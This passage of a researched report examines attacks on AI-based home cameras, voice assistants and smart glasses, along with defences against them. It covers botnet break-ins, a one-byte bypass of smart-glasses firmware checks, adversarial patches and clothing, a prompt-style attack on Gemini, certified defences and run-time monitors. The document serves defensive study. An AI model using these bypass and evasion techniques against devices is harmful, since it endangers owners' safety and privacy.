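The guessing rarely succeeded, but it worked because it was automatic and could be tried on many devices. In one evening, the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 devices three times, with success rates of zero, 0.044% and 0.38%. The best attempt would have opened about 200 devices. That rate is enough for an operator who will take any camera, though a burglar with one particular house in mind could not rely on a patterned shirt that worked 0.38% of the time.

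The operator also added a hidden account to the 1,923 cameras with the login flaws. Changing to a better password, the usual advice to owners, does not remove the account, and with most versions of the camera's software, neither does a factory reset.

Hunt.io has moderate confidence that the operator built the tools to pass access on to someone else, but SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* reports that the motive is unknown. The operator's software discarded pictures that were both dark and featureless, which suggests that the operator wanted cameras with something visible in view.

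In October, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned of further break-ins to Dahua cameras and recorders. According to *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026), the attackers changed settings and added accounts, though nobody has established a link with the summer campaign. Antoniuk also reports that in January 2024 Ukraine's security service said Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras on residential buildings in Kyiv, changed their viewing angles and streamed the footage to YouTube. Turning a camera away is also an effective way to stop it from detecting someone.

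### Code on a pair of glasses

In November 2026, a researcher known as pamoutaf showed that she could run her own software on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, explains that the glasses install certain software sent by the owner's phone. Up to version 126 of their firmware (built-in software), the glasses did not check whether this software came from Meta. Version 127 added a check, but a settings file from the phone could switch it off. The glasses verified the file's format but not whether it had been altered, so changing a single byte was enough to disable the check.

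The attack required access to the phone paired with the glasses, so a stranger could not carry it out over the internet. Antipov (2026) adds in *Android с сюрпризом за 500 евро* that her program had only the rights of an ordinary app. She did not show that it could take over the camera or steal recordings. She reported the flaws to Meta and assumes that the company has fixed them. An abusive partner with access to the phone is a more plausible attacker than a criminal group, although a group might do just as well with malicious software on the phone.

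Cheaper products may be less secure. Malwarebytes, which published Arntz's article, had already called some cheap smart glasses a security disaster in September. In November, the Dutch data protection authority advised people not to buy AI camera glasses after studying six types. One reason was that strangers nearby could connect to the glasses, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Dutch Privacy Watchdog Tells Consumers Not to Buy AI Smart Glasses*.

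### Which attacks turn up in real incidents

Other reports of real attacks on cameras also involve passwords and ordinary software flaws. TechRadar's *Dangerous new botnet targets webcams, routers across the world* describes Murdoc, a variant of Mirai that took over more than 1,000 devices, mostly through two known flaws that date from 2017 and 2024, judging by their catalogue numbers. SANS Internet Storm Center traced one automated break-in to a video recorder in Spain, which was made by Dahua, sold under another brand, and had presumably been hijacked too. The recorder logged in to another machine with a default password and issued ten commands in about two seconds. Hackers have also used camera software to get into company networks, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software*.

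None of these incidents depended on fooling or copying an AI model. The attack that opened windows through Gemini and the one that hid a Toyota from a Flock camera were both demonstrations. For now, attackers are far more likely to take control of a home camera through a weak password or an old flaw than by attacking its model.

However, these incidents cannot show how rare model attacks are. Security companies find botnets by watching network traffic and searching the attackers' servers. A burglar who gets past a detector leaves no such evidence, and the owner may conclude that the camera missed someone. Spies and botnet operators also gain nothing from making a camera miss a person, because spies need the camera to work and botnet operators need its processor and internet connection.

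The IEEE Computer Society reports a related complaint from Pajola and Conti, who say that most research on attacking AI uses test set-ups far removed from reality. They want researchers to start by asking who uses AI and why anyone would attack those people. For a home camera, those questions point first to attacks on the account and the software.

### Signatures and secure boot

A digital signature lets a device check that a file came from its maker and that nobody has changed it. The maker computes a hash *H*(*F*), a short fingerprint of the file *F*, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the company. The device holds only the matching public key, *pk*, and accepts the file with signature σ if:

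$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(pk,\, H(F),\, \sigma\big) = \text{true}$$

Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so the check fails. An attacker who takes the device apart finds the public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

Secure boot applies this check each time the device starts:

1. A small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip checks the boot loader, the first software to run.
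2. The boot loader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the apps, the AI model and the settings before it uses them.

Makers sometimes leave out part of the last step. Checking the operating system doesn't protect a detector if the detector's threshold is in an unsigned file that anyone with control of the device can edit. The Meta glasses checked software signatures, but the setting that turned this check on or off was in a file that the glasses did not check.

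Owners need to adjust some settings, so signing every setting at the factory would not work either. The maker could instead sign a permitted range, such as a threshold between 0.4 and 0.8, and let the owner choose within it. The list of labels can be fixed, because no owner needs the camera to label people as packages. Even then, an intruder with the owner's password could switch off alerts in the app.

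Updates need signatures as well, and a version number that can only go up. Otherwise an attacker could install an old update with a genuine signature and a known flaw. Even with these protections, every device will accept flawed software if its maker signs it, as a company might have done with the V4's software.

### Encrypted models and checks on weights

Encryption can keep a model secret in storage and during download, but the device has to decrypt the model before using it, so the key must be somewhere on the device. If every unit has the same key, an attacker needs to find it only once. Makers do reuse keys and credentials. All the Wyze cameras that Tracey and colleagues compared used the same key for their log files, and *Operation CameraSwarm* reports that every Dahua app contains the same credentials for the company's cloud service.

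A safer design gives each unit its own key, stored in a protected part of the chip. An intruder with full control of the main software could still read the decrypted model from memory, unless the model also runs in a protected area, which cheap chips may not have. Encryption also doesn't stop someone from using the model's answers to copy it.

A signature check at start-up cannot detect a bit that flips an hour later. For that, the device has to compute the hash of the weights again during use and compare it with the original:

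$$H(W_{\text{now}}) = H(W_{\text{original}})$$

Hashing a small model takes little time. A chip that can hash 20 megabytes per second would need about 75 milliseconds for a 1.5-megabyte model, and could spread the work over many frames. If the hash doesn't match the expected value, the device can reload the model from storage. The check should run in a protected part of the chip, since an intruder with full control could otherwise switch it off. It also has to cover the threshold and labels, because an attacker can change those without changing the weights.

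Shah and colleagues argue that hardware protections such as secure boot and encryption are not enough to stop attacks on AI. They are right about altered inputs, since an unmodified detector can still miss someone in a patterned coat. They also argue that these protections cannot easily keep up with models that continue to learn. This is less of a problem for a camera whose model changes only with updates, because its maker can sign the model file like any other software.

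## Avoiding catastrophic failure and achieving full security

Signatures and encryption do not stop every attack, so a camera maker has to decide what to promise. It could promise that the camera will very rarely allow severe harm, or that no attacker will be able to defeat it. These promises require different evidence and often different engineering.

### What each goal requires

A catastrophic failure is an error whose consequence is severe and hard to reverse. To avoid such failures, the maker chooses a level of harm *H* that it counts as catastrophic and a probability *e* that it is willing to accept, and then shows that:

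$$P(\text{harm} > H) \le e$$

The probability applies to expected use over a stated period, such as a year in an ordinary home. Expected use includes bad weather, flat batteries and some misuse, such as a burglar wearing a shirt bought online that is designed to fool the camera. Each situation counts in proportion to how often it happens.

Full security takes no account of frequency. If *A* is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, it requires that:

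$$\max_{a \in A} P(a \text{ succeeds}) = 0$$

Only the best attack matters here, even if nobody has thought of it yet.

Tests can support a limit on harm. If 5,000 realistic trials produce no catastrophic failure, the true rate of such failures is below 0.06% with 95% confidence. But 5,000 failed attacks show little about full security, because the next attacker may try something else. Full security requires a proof that covers every attack in *A*.

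Functional safety, the engineering of systems that must work when a hazard arises, already limits the probability of failure. The general international standard, IEC 61508, sets four levels for safety functions that are rarely needed. The lowest level allows a dangerous failure in up to one in ten cases where the function is needed, while the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. The standard was written for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, but a maker of locks or cameras could set its own limits in the same form.

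*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST guide to attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), measures security by risk, which combines the threat of an attack with the severity of its outcome. Security is therefore a matter of degree. The guide recommends no acceptable level of risk because that depends too much on the application, so a maker still has to choose *e*. It also leaves out errors that happen without an attacker, so a camera maker who followed only this guide could overlook errors caused by fog.

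### When two cameras miss the same intruder

Suppose a visible-light camera misses 2% of intruders and a thermal camera misses 3%. The system raises the alarm if either one detects someone. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss is:

$$0.02 \times 0.03 = 0.0006 = 0.06\%$$

The calculation that makes two mediocre cameras look like a very good system assumes that they fail independently, and even the weather can make that assumption false. Suppose 5% of break-ins happen in thick fog, when the visible camera misses 30% of intruders and the thermal camera misses 40%. On clear nights they miss 0.5% and 1.1%. Their overall miss rates are still about 2% and 3%, but about 0.6% of intruders get past both cameras, ten times the 0.06% expected if the failures were independent. Nearly all of these misses happen in fog.

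The detectors' failures stop being independent if an attacker deliberately targets both. The clothing made of printed fabric and aluminium film might evade both kinds of detector together 26% to 61% of the time. Those rates are per picture, but if they also held for a whole break-in and one intruder in 100 wore such clothing, the overall miss rate would rise from 0.06% to between 0.3% and 0.7%. The maker would still be keeping a promise to catch 99% of intruders, even though the system would be far from secure against those wearing the clothing.

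Each camera's failure rate is easy to measure, but multiplying the two rates gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. Testing both cameras together on the same people, in the same weather and clothes, takes thousands of trials but avoids that assumption.

### Why neither goal guarantees the other

A voice-controlled door lock could also require the owner to enter a code on a keypad before it opens. An attacker with an ultrasonic speaker might make the speech recogniser detect "unlock" every time, but the door would stay shut without the code. The lock would avoid catastrophic failure even though its AI model is completely insecure.

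Conversely, a detector might come with a proof that no printed patch below a certain size can hide a person, and still miss a burglar in fog. The proof still holds because nobody attacked the detector.

A burglar can also use fog as part of an attack by waiting for it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model makes an ordinary mistake. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack because each made some errors on normal test pictures. Whether a detector is fully secure therefore depends on whether its threat model lets the attacker choose when to break in.

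### How severe a failure is

A model's accuracy does not show how much harm its errors cause. The table gives examples for the three kinds of device.

| Device | Minor | Serious but recoverable | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | An alert for a cat | A missed parcel thief | A missed intruder who attacks someone, or private footage on the internet |
| Voice assistant | The wrong song | An unwanted purchase | A front door unlocked for a violent former partner |
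| AR or camera glasses | A label in the wrong place | A wrong turning | A blind wearer who falls down a staircase described as a flat path |

The same error can be more or less serious depending on the situation. Missing someone at the back door matters less when the house is empty than when a child is asleep upstairs. The camera usually cannot tell these situations apart, so the maker has to plan for the worse one.

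Some catastrophic failures involve no wrong decision by the AI. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they violate a system's availability, its integrity or people's privacy. Stealing a video violates privacy even if the detector labelled everyone in it correctly. Vassilev and colleagues also list attacks that waste a system's energy or time, which could drain the battery of a wireless doorbell before a break-in.

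Severity also depends on what the device controls. A speaker that can only play music cannot open a door, whatever it mishears.

### Training on attacks

Full security starts with a complete threat model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A maker could use these categories to state what its proof covers, for example "any printed pattern up to a given size, made by someone who has a copy of the model". The maker would then need a defence that works against every attack the statement covers.

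The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds an attack to every step of ordinary training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights. The "max" is the attacker's usual search for the most harmful change, and the "min" adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered picture right. If each altered picture takes ten gradient steps, training needs about 11 times as much computation. The finished model is no larger or slower, which makes the method attractive for small devices.

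But the model learns to resist only the kind of change used in training. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of this kind for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by no more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ignored this limit and altered only the background, so that people could still read the digits. The defence resisted none of these attacks. Even drawing a line across the picture at a random angle worked, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model.

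That 2018 result was for a simple task, but training also gave a thermal person detector little protection against the insulated coat. According to Gilmer and colleagues, many defences also increase errors on ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who is just hoping for a mistake.

Adversarial training also does not guarantee security. The attack used in training finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one, so a better attack may find another. Gilmer and colleagues report that later tests showed that 18 published defences were weaker than first claimed.

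Defensive distillation trains a network so that its gradients become extremely small. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The gradients used to compute the attack had shrunk by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>, which left the attacker almost nothing to follow. But the model's errors remained, and in 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found them with a different calculation. The right test is therefore an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single defence deals with all attacks.

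### Proofs against patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that covers a stated class of attacks, including those by someone who knows everything about the defence. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence against patches, and it works with any image classifier. The patch can be anywhere in the picture and show anything, but the defender must set a maximum size for it in advance.

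The idea is to cover parts of the picture until the patch disappears:

1. The software covers a different square of the picture each time, usually 36 squares in all, and runs the classifier on each version. The squares overlap so that at least one of them hides the whole patch.
2. If all the answers agree, the software returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, it takes each version with a minority answer and adds every possible second square. If the answer never changes, the software returns it.
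4. If no minority answer passes this test, the software returns the majority answer.

Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be any two squares from the set *M*, and let ⊙ mean covering the picture with them. The guarantee holds for a picture *x* with the correct label *y* if:

$$f(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in M$$

This condition concerns the clean picture, before anyone adds a patch. If the first square hides the patch, the result is identical to the clean picture with the same square on it, so the classifier gives the right answer wherever the second square goes. A wrong answer cannot pass the same test, because one of the second squares will hide the patch and the classifier will then give the right answer.

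Large squares make it harder to recognise what is left of the picture. To remove a patch *p* pixels wide with squares placed every *s* pixels, each square must be *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture, with six positions in each direction, *s* is 33, so each square is 64 pixels wide and covers four times the area of the patch.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 84.8% to 83.9%. The proof held for 62.1% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image, and for 20.5% against a patch covering a quarter of it. Where the proof did not hold, an attack may or may not exist. In a smaller test, the proof held for fewer pictures against two 1% patches (45.8%) than against one 2% patch (63.2%).

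### How well the proofs carry over to home devices

Adversarial patches are harder to defend against when the important detail is small, as it is on many traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser could guarantee correct classification for only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs when used with normally trained classifiers. A square over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the classifiers on partly covered signs raised the guaranteed share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. One classifier had only 730,000 weights, few enough to run on many cheap devices. A doorbell detector would probably need similar training to recognise people who are partly hidden.

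Later methods try to reduce the computation. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of covering, so computation grows linearly with the number of covering squares instead of quadratically. The paper reports a guarantee for 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch. But by its formula, the setting behind this result needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 squares, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 runs.

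The guarantee also looks less secure in this setting. Six squares hide the patch, and the software returns an answer that appears exactly six times. The patch stays at least partly visible in all the other versions, so an attacker who can control the answers for those versions might make a wrong label appear exactly six times too. The paper's four theorems are about how the squares cover a patch and do not rule this out.

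Security cameras usually have to find people, not just classify pictures. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws lines across the picture, covers everything on one side of each line and runs the detector on the other side. At least one line leaves the attacker's patch covered and may leave enough of the person visible to detect. The method can run without knowing the patch's size, but the proof of its robustness depends on that size. The team notes that nobody can certify a system against an attacker without limits.

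The table compares the methods. An object counts as guaranteed if the detector finds any part of it and labels it correctly, which is enough for an alert.

| Method and task | Size of patch | Accuracy lost on unaltered pictures | Guaranteed share | Model runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, photographs | 2% | 0.9 points | 62.1% | 36 to 666 |
| CertMask, photographs | 2% | 0.3 points | 75.5%, with the doubt above | 1,176 |
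| PatchCleanser with special training, traffic signs | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 60.0% | 36 to 666 |
| ObjectSeeker, everyday scenes | 1%, on the object | About 1 point | 11.7% to 15.5% of objects | About 120 |

The last row is the closest match to a home camera, and it has the weakest guarantee. A patch covering 1% of the picture is also a realistic size. On a widescreen camera with a 90-degree view, a shirt half a metre wide and 70 centimetres tall fills about 1% of the picture at four metres and about 4% at two metres.

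The computing would be slow on small devices. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture on the research team's hardware. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but reduced the guaranteed share to 44.3%. If one run of a detector takes 50 milliseconds on a camera's chip, 36 runs take 1.8 seconds and 666 take 33 seconds. A patch triggers the longer calculation, and an intruder who crosses the garden in six seconds would be gone before it finished. Xiang and colleagues suggest protecting only some frames of a video, which would help if the chosen frames show the person clearly.

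The percentages also describe results across a test set, so they don't show whether a camera is right about the person now at the door. In use, it is unknown whether a picture already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that the earlier covering methods can never certify a picture that already contains a patch if the patch fools the undefended model. Its own method covers up to four squares at once and certified 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures, with a patch 16 pixels wide. Certifying the 50,000 pictures of the validation set took 34 hours on a powerful graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

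None of these proofs covers an ultrasonic command, an instruction in a calendar invitation or a coat that changes the wearer's heat pattern. A fully secure device would need a proof for each of these attacks and for the software that runs the defences.

### Limiting what a mistake can do

Containment accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong and limits what follows. The probability of severe harm is a product:

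$$P(\text{severe harm}) = P(\text{wrong decision}) \times P(\text{severe harm} \mid \text{wrong decision})$$

Adversarial training and certified defences lower the chance that an attack fools the model. Containment lowers the chance that a fooled model leads to catastrophic failure, which is often much easier to do. Suppose a door lock requires a random four-digit code and allows three tries. Even if an attacker can make the voice assistant accept every false command, they have at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code.

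Confirmation has to come by a route the attacker does not control. A spoken "yes" was not enough to protect Gemini's users, because the attacker could make the assistant ask a misleading question. A keypad or a button on a locked phone is better, because sound in the room cannot trigger it. For a payment, the phone should also show the amount and the recipient.

Too many confirmations would make a voice assistant pointless, so makers have to choose where to require them. An assistant could switch the alarm on without a check but need a code to switch it off. Even an action that seems safe can cause harm, though, if an abusive partner uses it to lock someone out.

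Limiting an assistant's permissions removes the dangerous action. The assistant might be able to report whether the door is locked but have no command for opening it. A safety device without AI can also set a limit. A boiler with its own temperature cut-out will not overheat, whatever command an assistant sends. *Functional Safety and AI Systems*, a 2024 technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, includes this use of a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls.

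A safe default is what a device does when it is unsure, and it depends on the device. A speaker can decline to act. A camera can save the clip for later, and a headset that loses track of its position can remove virtual objects from the view. A lock should stay shut to people outside but always let people inside open it, in case of fire.

Attackers can also trigger the default on purpose, for example by playing noise so that the lock won't open for its owner. Xiang and colleagues make this objection to Minority Reports, an earlier defence that gives no answer when it detects a patch, because an attacker could stop it from ever giving one. That would be unacceptable in a driverless car, but a home camera's alert that it can't identify something could still be useful.

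Containment works best when an error leads to an action that can be blocked. A camera that misses an intruder takes no action, so there is nothing to block. A different kind of sensor can help, such as a magnetic switch on the door, which works regardless of what the intruder is wearing. If the switch misses 1% of openings, independently of the cameras, an intruder whose clothes fool both cameras 61% of the time would get past all three sensors about 0.6% of the time. But the switch detects the intruder only once the door is open, and a window would need its own switch.

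Smart glasses have a similar problem, because a blind wearer may act on a wrong answer at once. For questions about stairs and traffic, the assistant could describe what the camera shows and tell the wearer to check with a cane. This makes the assistant less helpful where the wearer most wants help, but wrongly saying that the path is clear can cause an injury that a later correction can't undo.

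Human review can correct some errors before they do lasting damage. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. Someone may look at the photograph, and a person who receives a ticket by mistake can challenge it. But reviewers also make mistakes, and when the camera is in a home, they see only what it sends them.

### Would a real attacker bother?

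Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that much research on defences assumed unrealistic limits on attackers. More than 50 papers assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. The team looked for a real product where an attacker's changes would have to be invisible to people, and found none.

Attackers usually have easier options than an attack designed to fool the AI. To make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of AI and works in any light. A driver can cover a number plate or spray it to cause glare. A person trying to get past both a face scanner and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned glasses, which fool only the scanner. A hidden voice command is useful only if the assistant does not answer aloud, since that would alert the people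 in the room.

They wanted researchers to start with a real system and a plausible attacker, and to count the cost of a defence when no attacker is present. If a defence loses *c* points of accuracy on normal pictures and gains *g* points under attack, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of pictures under attack exceeds:

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For one adversarially trained model, the share was 7.1%. Very few homes face anything close to that. For PatchCleanser on ImageNet, it would be at most about 1.4% if a patch always fooled the undefended model. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and missing a burglar can be much worse than a thousand false alerts about cats.

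Ian Goodfellow, a member of the team, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought the number of possible errors mattered less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. An attacker can use a successful pattern every night, while an ordinary mistake may never happen again.

Defenders of the research can also reply that attacks become easier over time. Vassilev and colleagues write that the sophistication and impact of attacks on AI have been "increasing steadily". But the evidence in home devices is mostly single cases, such as the researcher who got past Google's new protections by trial and error.

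Repetition makes the stronger case. If an attack costs *D* to develop and *c*<sub>1</sub> to use on each of *N* devices, the cost per device is:

$$\frac{D}{N} + c_1$$

An attack that costs $50,000 to develop and is used on 100,000 identical speakers costs 50 cents per speaker, plus *c*<sub>1</sub>. *c*<sub>1</sub> is close to zero for a malicious recording or calendar invitation, but for a patterned coat it includes a burglar's time and the risk of arrest at every house. Gilmer and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for coats and printed patterns, where covering the lens is usually easier, but much weaker for attacks delivered as sound files or text.

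A limit on harm should also account for many copies of a device failing at once. Suppose a maker has sold a million speakers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophic failure in a year. That could mean about 100 separate accidents a year, or a one in 10,000 chance each year that a single attack makes all million speakers fail together. Both average 100 failures a year, but emergency services could cope only with the separate accidents. The maker would therefore need a second limit, on the probability that speakers fail in more than a certain number of homes at once.

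The lock with the four-digit code passes the first test but may fail the second. Someone who can reach a million such locks and try three codes on each would open about 300 of them. Requiring a button press at the door would stop that attacker, but the owner could then no longer unlock the door from work to let in a guest.

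## Detecting attacks while the device is running

A run-time monitor runs beside the main model during use and flags suspicious inputs or outputs, which gives the device a chance to respond even when the model has made a mistake. For a doorbell camera, the monitor only has to establish that the answer "nobody there" is currently unreliable; it doesn't need to know the right answer.

A monitor receives the picture *x*, the model's output *f*(*x*) and sometimes other information *z*, such as the model's internal values or a reading from another sensor. It computes a score *D* from these and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold:

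$$\text{alarm if} \quad D\big(x, f(x), z\big) > \theta$$

Monitors differ mainly in how they compute *D*.

### Scores for unfamiliar pictures

Models tend to be less reliable on pictures unlike the ones they learned from, and an out-of-distribution score measures how unfamiliar a picture is. In one common version, the maker stores the model's internal values *h* for many training pictures. The monitor then measures how far a new picture is from the fifth most similar one, *x*<sub>(5)</sub>:

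$$D(x) = \big\| h(x) - h(x_{(5)}) \big\|$$

But a model can get unfamiliar pictures right and still make mistakes on familiar ones. For example, a detector may work perfectly in a garden under the first snow of the year, while detectors often miss a person half hidden by a parked car, which is a familiar sight.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether such scores could pick out the pictures in which a YOLOv8 detector had missed someone. On a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%, three out-of-distribution scores reached only 52.5% to 54.3% on ordinary photographs. They reached 52.4% to 68.9% on drawings, paintings and scenes in bad weather, which differ more from the training pictures.

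### A second model that reviews the first

Zimmermann and colleagues got much better results by training a monitor on the detector's actual misses. It uses DINO, a large general-purpose image model, as a second opinion. Small networks convert the detector's internal values and DINO's description of the same picture into two lists of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*. In training, the lists come to point in the same direction when the detector has found everyone, and in different directions when it has missed someone. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

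$$s(x) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The monitor rejects a picture if *s* is below 0.843, a threshold chosen to give false alarms on 5% of the pictures in which the detector missed nobody. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all the pictures and 84.5% in those the monitor accepted. Using out-of-distribution scores to reject pictures instead raised the share found to 65.5% at most. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised it from 66.1% to 71.4%.

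These figures leave out the people in the rejected pictures, whom the device still has to find another way. The test photographs also contain four people on average, while a home camera mostly films scenes with nobody in them, so the false-alarm rate on a home camera could be quite different. DINO adds 86 million weights to the computation for every picture. The team did not measure the delay this causes, but suggests checking only every few frames.

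A maker could save more computing by sending only doubtful pictures to the second model, for instance those with a person score between 0.3 and 0.6. This would catch many ordinary errors. But an effective adversarial pattern can push the score far below 0.3, so the camera should also send some pictures in which the detector found no one, chosen at random or because a motion sensor has fired.

The second model can also be a language model that processes several frames together. In an example from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model given seven frames of driving data identified an attack because a stop sign became a speed limit sign in the fourth frame. Such models can take seconds to respond, as VIM-Sense did with AR content, so they are better suited to reviewing a saved clip than to stopping someone at the door.

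### Finding and masking patches

Some monitors search the picture for the most likely position of an adversarial patch and cover or blur that area before the detector runs. This is usually faster than certified defences, which cover every possible position in turn, but it provides no proof that the defence will work.

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, present a method for small devices. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much the pixel values in one part of a picture reveal about those in another. For a small window *P* and its neighbours *N*, it is:

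$$I(P;N) = \sum_{p,\,n} \Pr(p,n)\, \log \frac{\Pr(p,n)}{\Pr(p)\,\Pr(n)}$$

The team found unusually high values where a window overlapped a patch. The method has three steps:

1. It divides the picture into overlapping windows about 50 pixels wide.
2. It ranks the windows by how easily a series of simple yes-or-no splits separates them from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer splits.
3. It simplifies the most unusual windows, keeping 85% to 90% of their information. This is meant to remove the patch's effect and leave normal content recognisable.

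PatchBlock raised a person detector's average precision from 14.28% to 92.86% on one set of photographs when tested against the patch that the Leuven team published in 2019. These percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The method took 1.38 seconds per picture on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer more powerful than the chips in most home cameras. At 15 frames a second, it could check only about one frame in 21. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes how to save time by fully searching only certain frames and predicting where the patch will be in the frames between them.

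As written, PatchBlock also treats a fixed share of windows in every picture, even if the picture has no patch. To raise an alarm, it would need a rule for how unusual a window must be.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 pictures with 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.7% across 11 detectors. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. NutNet took about 0.07 seconds per picture on the team's equipment, while PAD took about 30 seconds. Against one published patch, NutNet achieved 87% and the certified method ObjectSeeker 69%, but NutNet has no proof of protection against attackers who know how it works.

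PAD did less well against printed patches filmed with a phone because it tended to mistake people for patches. A defence that covers those areas can hide the person the camera is meant to detect. The camera could avoid this by running the detector on both the original and the masked picture and alerting the owner if the detector finds a person in either, although this doubles the detector's computation.

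### Checking movement over time

People do not usually vanish in the middle of a lawn or turn into cars, so a monitor can check whether the detector's results make sense from one frame to the next. PercepGuard, a monitor built for self-driving cars, looks at the boxes *b* that the detector drew around an object in the last ten frames. It works out which kind of object *c* usually has boxes that change shape and move in this way, and compares the result with the detector's label:

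$$\text{alarm if} \quad \arg\max_c\, P(c \mid b_{t-9}, \dots, b_t) \neq \text{label}$$

VOGUES, a similar system, runs a separate detector and checks that its box *B*<sub>1</sub> and the tracker's box *B*<sub>2</sub> overlap sufficiently:

$$\frac{\text{area}(B_1 \cap B_2)}{\text{area}(B_1 \cup B_2)} \ge 0.5$$

It also checks that the person's pose changes naturally, and raises an alarm if either test fails.

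Both systems need the detector to draw a box around the person first. If a patterned coat prevents this from the moment its wearer enters the picture, there is no track to break off and nothing to compare. A coat that works in only some frames is easier to catch, because the person's box keeps appearing and disappearing.

Attacks can also target the tracker. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulated the blur and noise that physical interference causes in camera images. One tracker's score for keeping identities consistent fell by 36 points, and even trackers with stronger detectors lost eight or nine points. The attacks worked better in crowded scenes, so they may matter less for garden cameras than for station cameras.

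### Comparing different sensors

A movement check based on the camera's own boxes can fail along with the camera. A separate sensor avoids this if the attacker cannot affect both in the same way. The simplest comparison uses a motion or heat sensor *m* and the camera's detector *c*, each of which is 1 when it finds something and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{alarm if} \quad m = 1 \ \text{ and } \ c = 0$$

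This check could expose a person in a printed shirt, because their body still moves and gives off heat. But it does not work if the camera detects the person and labels them as something harmless, as the Wyze camera did when a researcher held up a photograph of a dog.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied the same problem with drone boats disguised as fishing or leisure boats. The monitor takes the camera's label *k* and checks whether radar shows the boat moving as that kind of boat normally would. It looks at the boat's speed *v* and at how fast it is approaching the harbour, *u*:

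$$\text{alarm if} \quad v > v_k \ \text{ or } \ u > u_k$$

In simulations based on recorded boat movements, the approach check flagged 94% to 95% of attackers disguised as leisure boats that headed straight for the harbour at 15 to 20 knots. The speed check alone flagged 12%. An attacker who stays below both limits is not flagged, but needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. A boat that turns towards the harbour late may leave only about a minute's warning.

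A home camera with a depth sensor could similarly flag an object labelled "dog" as suspicious if it is as tall as the door. For cameras that already have a thermal sensor, Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch between the visible and thermal pictures as a warning sign, but they give no false-alarm rate.

### 1,296 false alarms a day

The table shows the false alarms and delay reported in the tests. The figures for PercepGuard and VOGUES come from *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones that follow people.

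| Monitor | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Second model with DINO | 5% of pictures in which the detector missed nobody | Not measured |
| PatchBlock | Not reported | 1.38 s per picture on a Jetson Orin Nano |
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Ten frames, or 0.7 s at 15 frames a second |
| VOGUES | 3.7%, or 66.3% when the person opens an ordinary umbrella | Not measured |
| Camera and radar | 4.9% of harmless boats | Depends on the boat's course |

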